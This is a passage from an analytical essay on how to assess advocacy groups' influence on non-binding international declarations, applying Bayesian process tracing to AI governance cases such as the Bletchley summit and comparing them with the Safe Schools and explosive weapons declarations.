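The press release barely changes the estimate because the group would probably have issued it anyway. The table assumes a 95% chance of a release if the campaign was decisive and a 90% chance if it wasn't. Greg Sadler's claim of credit for Australia's institute is similarly weak evidence, because a campaigner who was wrong would have said much the same.

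If the analyst finds both the meeting and the internal note, and the two are independent evidence, she can multiply the odds by 2 and then by 10, which gives about 90%. If the note is just an official's record of the meeting, she has counted part of the evidence twice. Similarly, when five newspapers repeat one press release, the other four add almost nothing to the first.

The starting figure matters too. An analyst who began at 10% would reach only 53% after finding the same internal note. One study gives some reason to start low with AI. *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a student research project by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues at the Graduate Institute in Geneva, surveyed and interviewed experts on AI governance. They considered civil society and academic researchers the most trustworthy participants, but thought these groups lacked the power to shape the results. These opinions are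 about influence in general, though, and a particular campaign may be an exception.

Researchers disagree about whether numbers like these are worth calculating. Critics complain that the method's proponents give too little guidance on how to carry it out. *Understanding Bayesianism*, a reply by the method's defenders, is much more positive about what the method can add to qualitative research.

 

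*Process Tracing Innovations in Practice*, a paper on evaluating development projects, recommends a "middle path" in which evaluators use the tests and graded descriptions of the evidence but don't calculate probabilities. This suits declarations, since nobody can justify choosing a starting probability of 30% over 35%. Doing the calculation is still good practice, because a campaigner then has to ask how likely the evidence would be if she were wrong.

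Evaluators have tried process tracing on advocacy. *Straws-in-the-wind, Hoops and Smoking Guns* (Punton and Welle, 2015) draws on two early attempts, one on Oxfam's part in advancing universal health care in Ghana and one on a hunger index meant to influence policy in Tanzania. In *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation*, Befani and Stedman-Bryce (2017) used the Ghanaian health campaign to demonstrate a version of the method with explicit probabilities. They hoped this would make evaluators less likely to confirm what they already believed.

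Process tracing can't measure the size of a campaign's effect. Befani and Mayne, in *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis*, present their version as a way to increase confidence that a programme had an impact, not to measure it. A group can therefore use the method to support the claim that it helped secure a signature, but not that it was responsible for 40% of the decision.

### Where to look for evidence

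Released correspondence is usually the best place to start. A request under a freedom of information law should cover both ministers and officials, and it should ask for the advice on whether to sign as well as the incoming letters, which show only that a group wrote and not whether anyone used what it sent. If the government releases a complete file and the group doesn't appear in it, the group's claim becomes much weaker. The same absence from a heavily redacted file doesn't weaken the claim in this way.

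Meeting registers are useful for hoop tests. British departments, for example, regularly publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations. Each entry gives a date and a brief subject, so it can show that a group had access before a decision, but not what anybody said. The lists also leave out most phone calls and meetings with junior officials, who often write the first draft of the advice.

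To trace wording, a researcher needs at least an early draft, the group's dated comments and a later draft. If a phrase is missing from the early draft but appears in the comments and then in the later draft, the group has a strong case that it contributed the phrase. With only the final text, the researcher can't tell where the phrase came from. The researcher should also check whether governments had already agreed to the same words elsewhere.

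Officials can fill gaps in the documents, especially after they have changed jobs. An interviewer should first ask what changed the government's mind and mention the group only later, because people tend to be polite about a visitor's work. It also helps to interview someone who opposed signing, because an opponent's complaint that campaigners won the argument is stronger evidence than a friendly official's thanks.

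Comparisons with similar countries can show whether a campaign was necessary. ControlAI campaigned heavily in the British Parliament, but Britain did not sign the Call for Control. Finland and Norway launched the Call, although no documented campaign had asked them to. This suggests that parliamentary pressure was neither necessary nor sufficient, but the comparison is imperfect because ControlAI wanted a ban on superintelligence and had not asked Britain to sign the Call. A fairer test would compare two governments with similar alliances and industries, where only one had faced a campaign to sign the declaration.

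### Five AI cases graded

Advocates can help put a subject on a government's agenda without affecting which governments sign the resulting text, so the table grades the two effects separately. "Weak" means that the known facts fit advocacy and other explanations about equally well. "Moderate" means that the timing fits and at least one fact is clearly more likely if advocates mattered. "Strong" would require internal records or testimony from the officials involved, and no case meets that standard. "None documented" means only that no public evidence connects advocates to the result.

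| Case | Did advocacy put the matter on the agenda? | Did advocacy change who signed? | What could change the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the Bletchley summit | Moderate | None documented | British papers on the decision to hold a summit |
| New Zealand joining Bletchley | None documented | None documented | Letters from Britain and from outside groups |
| Australia's AI safety institute | Moderate | None documented; Australia signed in Seoul ten months before the open letter | Ministers' briefings from 2025 |
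| Call for Control | Weak | None documented | Records of the calls between leaders' offices |
| Paris Call | None documented | None documented for governments or companies; four groups signed for themselves | French drafts and invitation lists |

The grade for Bletchley rests mostly on Sunak's quoting the CAIS statement on extinction. He would have been less likely to quote it if it had meant nothing to him, but he did so almost five months after he announced the summit, when he needed arguments for it. If British papers show that officials were planning a summit before CAIS published the statement on 30 May 2023, the statement fails a hoop test as the trigger. The Future of Life Institute's letter from March would still pass.

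The evidence that campaigners helped secure Australia's AI safety institute rates higher than "weak", because they made a specific request directly to the minister who later announced it. But according to a release on EIN Presswire, the Tech Policy Design Institute and the youth mental health group Prevention United had also asked for an institute. The same release says the safety community's calls date back to 2023, before Australia signed in Seoul. Campaigners may therefore have influenced the signature too, but they haven't published evidence that they did.

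The evidence that advocacy contributed to the Call for Control is rated "weak". Støre had contact with Maria Ressa, and two non-profits helped with the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, but neither fact is clearly connected to the Call's text. Støre himself explained the Call by citing the company heads' warnings.

The column on who signed is empty partly because so little research has been done. Nobody appears to have published the internal advice behind any of these signatures, and a researcher who obtained one good file could change a grade within a month.

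### How a coalition got its guidelines into the Safe Schools Declaration

The record of advocacy is much better for a non-binding declaration outside AI, the Safe Schools Declaration. Governments that endorse it promise to protect education during armed conflict and to limit soldiers' use of schools. In *Reflections from the Safe Schools Declaration process for future international political commitments*, Minor (2019) reconstructed the negotiations from internal correspondence and conversations with participants. She wrote for Article 36, a British non-profit that worked with the campaigners, so this is an insider's account, but it includes successive drafts that others can check.

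The Global Coalition to Protect Education from Attack (GCPEA), whose members include Human Rights Watch, Save the Children and two UN agencies, led a two-year process to write guidelines on keeping armed forces out of schools. In June 2014 Norway invited a few interested governments to discuss what to do with the finished guidelines, and someone suggested a declaration through which states could support them. Norway circulated the first draft on 30 January 2015 and launched the declaration in Oslo on 29 May.

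Norway wrote the drafts, but they clearly contain the coalition's ideas. The first draft used the coalition's analysis of the problem and recommendations from its research. The final text names the guidelines and commits states to use them. Norway also refused to renegotiate the guidelines, which protected them from the weakening that negotiation usually brings. This is close to conclusive evidence that the coalition influenced the content, and no AI safety group has comparable evidence.

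The drafters softened the commitment to the guidelines. At first, states would have had to "adopt and implement" them. By May, this had become a commitment to use them and bring them into domestic policy "as far as possible and appropriate". The drafters also limited the declaration to armed conflict, while earlier drafts had covered other violence too.

Germany wanted to go much further. It proposed a text that merely commended the guidelines and removed almost every other commitment, arguing that more states could then sign. Australia, Canada, Denmark, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the UK were among its supporters. Norway and its partners turned the proposal down and launched with 37 states. In Minor (2021), in *The Safe Schools Declaration*, a follow-up paper,

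 the same author judged that they had chosen well, because many of the objectors had joined since.

The official list, the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Safe Schools Declaration*, had 122 names in November 2025. Germany is on it, as are Australia, Canada, Denmark, France and the UK, which had supported its proposal. Japan, Russia and South Korea are not. The figures for 2017 and 2019 below are totals from Minor's attendance records for two review conferences.

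| Date | Endorsers | Average number joining per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| May 2015, launch in Oslo | 37 | |
| March 2017, conference in Buenos Aires | 59 | 12 |
| May 2019, conference in Palma | 89 | 14 |
| July 2021 | 109 | 9 |
| November 2025 | 122 | 3 |

The coalition worked on sceptical governments one at a time, when each country's politics were favourable. It also used the conferences, which were open to states that hadn't endorsed the declaration. Of the 48 such states that went to Buenos Aires, 22 later endorsed it. Some of them had probably gone because they were already considering it, so we can't credit the conference with all 22 endorsements.

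Britain is the best case for the claim that campaigners changed who signed. It strongly resisted the declaration at first. Save the Children, Human Rights Watch and others then pressed it to join, partly through a public campaign with British schoolchildren. The government's internal legal review also found that its policy and practice already largely matched the commitments. Britain joined, and in 2018 it updated its military policy.

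The campaign passes the hoop test, but the review matters as much, and Minor lists both causes without weighing them. Ministers may have ordered the review because of the campaign, in which case the campaign may have been decisive, or lawyers may have done it anyway and found that signing had few drawbacks. A researcher could ask for the review and the request that prompted it.

The coalition had advantages that AI campaigners lack. It asked for one narrow change in behaviour, had precise wording ready, and found a government willing to lead for years. The AI red lines campaign had no comparable guidelines for a friendly government to adopt. Norway, the host, also helped to fund the coalition, so the two were not fully independent.

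### The declaration on explosive weapons

Minor wrote her 2019 paper as advice for another negotiation, on the bombing and shelling of towns and cities. The International Network on Explosive Weapons, a coalition of non-profits, had campaigned on the subject since 2011. Ireland led the talks from 2019, settled the text in June 2022 and launched it in Dublin that November with more than 80 states, including the US, the UK and France. Russia, China and Israel did not join.

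The network had wanted states to avoid using explosive weapons with wide-area effects in populated areas. The endorsers instead promised to adopt policies of "restricting or refraining as appropriate" from using explosive weapons there when they could expect this to harm civilians. The campaigners clearly helped put the problem on the agenda, since they had worked on it for eight years before the talks. They had less success with the central promise, which leaves commanders to judge what is appropriate.

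Ireland put successive drafts online, along with written comments from states and organisations, so anyone can compare what the network asked for with what changed. That comparison isn't possible for the AI declarations. Unlike with the Safe Schools Declaration, most endorsers joined at the launch, and only a handful had followed by 2025. Ireland had spent longer negotiating and accepted softer wording, so there were fewer hesitant governments left to win over.

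The two declarations are not independent successes for the same method, because Article 36, Human Rights Watch and Save the Children worked on both. Governments that had dealt with these groups on the first declaration knew what to expect on the second.

### What endorsers did afterwards

Some governments changed their rules after joining the Safe Schools Declaration. Mali and Nigeria brought the guidelines into national policy. According to GCPEA's *Use the Guidelines for Protecting Schools and Universities From Military Use*, the Central African Republic made occupying a school a crime in 2020, with a prison sentence of 10 to 20 years, and Colombia adopted an action plan after it joined in 2022. But Minor found the overall record mixed, and suggested that states may have felt less urgency because the declaration wasn't legally binding. The declaration has no formal reporting system, so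 GCPEA collects much of the evidence on compliance itself.

Before its ten-year review, GCPEA reported in a fact sheet that incidents of military use of schools had fallen by more than half. The review, *Protecting Education in Conflict* (2025), called the declaration an internationally accepted standard but also recorded a 20% rise in attacks on education in 2022 and 2023. NDTV reported at least 8,566 attacks in the following two years, an increase of more than 40%. Military use of schools nearly doubled to about 1,900 cases, according to the Particle.news summary *Attacks on Education Rise More Than 40% Worldwide, GCPEA Report Finds*.

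These figures are more credible because they come from a coalition that would have preferred to report a fall. They don't show that the declaration failed. NDTV named Colombia, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Ethiopia, Haiti, Palestine and Ukraine as the places with the most attacks. All but Ethiopia have endorsed the declaration, but a government's signature doesn't restrain an armed gang or a foreign army on its territory, and neither Russia nor Israel has signed.

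The earlier fall doesn't show that the declaration worked, either, since wars start and end for other reasons. A useful study would look only at what national armies do, comparing endorsers' armies with those of similar states that didn't sign, before and after each signature. Even then, the governments most willing to sign would be those that had already decided to leave schools alone. For the explosive weapons declaration, worldwide casualty figures are weak evidence of its effect because the wars in Sudan and Gaza began within a year of the launch.

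### Theories of advocacy networks and norms

Political scientists have studied campaigns like these since the 1990s. In their 1998 book *Activists Beyond Borders*, Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink described transnational advocacy networks, in which campaigners, experts and sympathetic officials in several countries exchange information and work for a shared cause. In their best-known idea, the "boomerang", a group whose own government won't listen asks allies abroad for help, and they press that government.

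Keck and Sikkink also distinguished several kinds of success: getting attention for an issue, changing what governments say, changing procedures, changing policy and changing behaviour. A group can achieve the first two without the rest. They described a tactic called "accountability politics", in which campaigners hold a government to something it has already said. Australians for AI Safety did this with the Seoul Declaration.

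The same year, Martha Finnemore and Sikkink published a theory of how norms, or shared standards of proper behaviour, spread. "Norm entrepreneurs" first persuade a few governments. Once enough have joined, a "cascade" follows, as others sign to look respectable or keep up with their peers. In the last stage, people take the norm for granted. Finnemore and Sikkink thought the cascade rarely began before a third of the world's states had joined, and that its start also depended on which states they were. Their example was the campaign against landmines, where support rose from about 60 states to more than 120 in the second half of 1997.

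The Safe Schools Declaration fits the cascade theory only loosely. It passed a third of UN members, about 64, between 2017 and 2019. The pace rose slightly, from 12 new endorsers a year to 14, and then fell. Part of the slowdown was unavoidable because fewer states remained outside, but a cascade should have produced a sharper rise. The New Delhi declaration on AI had 87 states almost at once, but that doesn't show a cascade towards safer AI, because the endorsers had promised so little. The theory's point that it matters which states join is more useful here. A norm about frontier AI would need the US and China, just as a landmine ban needs countries that make and use mines.

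Critics think this research gives campaigners too much credit. Many early studies examined famous successes, but studying only successful campaigns can't show what made them succeed. Charli Carpenter studied causes that never gained wide support and found that a few large organisations often act as gatekeepers, deciding which issues the others take seriously. Clifford Bob argued that groups compete for support much as sellers compete for customers, so the best-marketed cause can win more support than a more urgent one. Amitav Acharya objected to the view that norms spread outwards from Western activists, arguing that local leaders choose which foreign ideas to accept and reshape them to fit their own traditions.

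Realists, who explain world politics mainly by power and interest, object more simply that governments sign when it suits them and campaigners take credit for decisions that governments would have made anyway. Britain's legal review on safe schools partly supports them, since signing turned out to require little change. But self-interest doesn't explain why Britain spent years refusing a commitment that required so little, and the campaigners at least made it reconsider.

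Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui found in 2005 that governments which ratified human rights treaties often went on to treat people no better, and sometimes worse. They also found that practices improved where countries had closer ties to international civil society, whose members could use the empty promises as leverage. They studied binding treaties on repression, and the pattern may not apply to AI declarations. If it does, a group that wants to show its value should record what it did after the signature as well as before.
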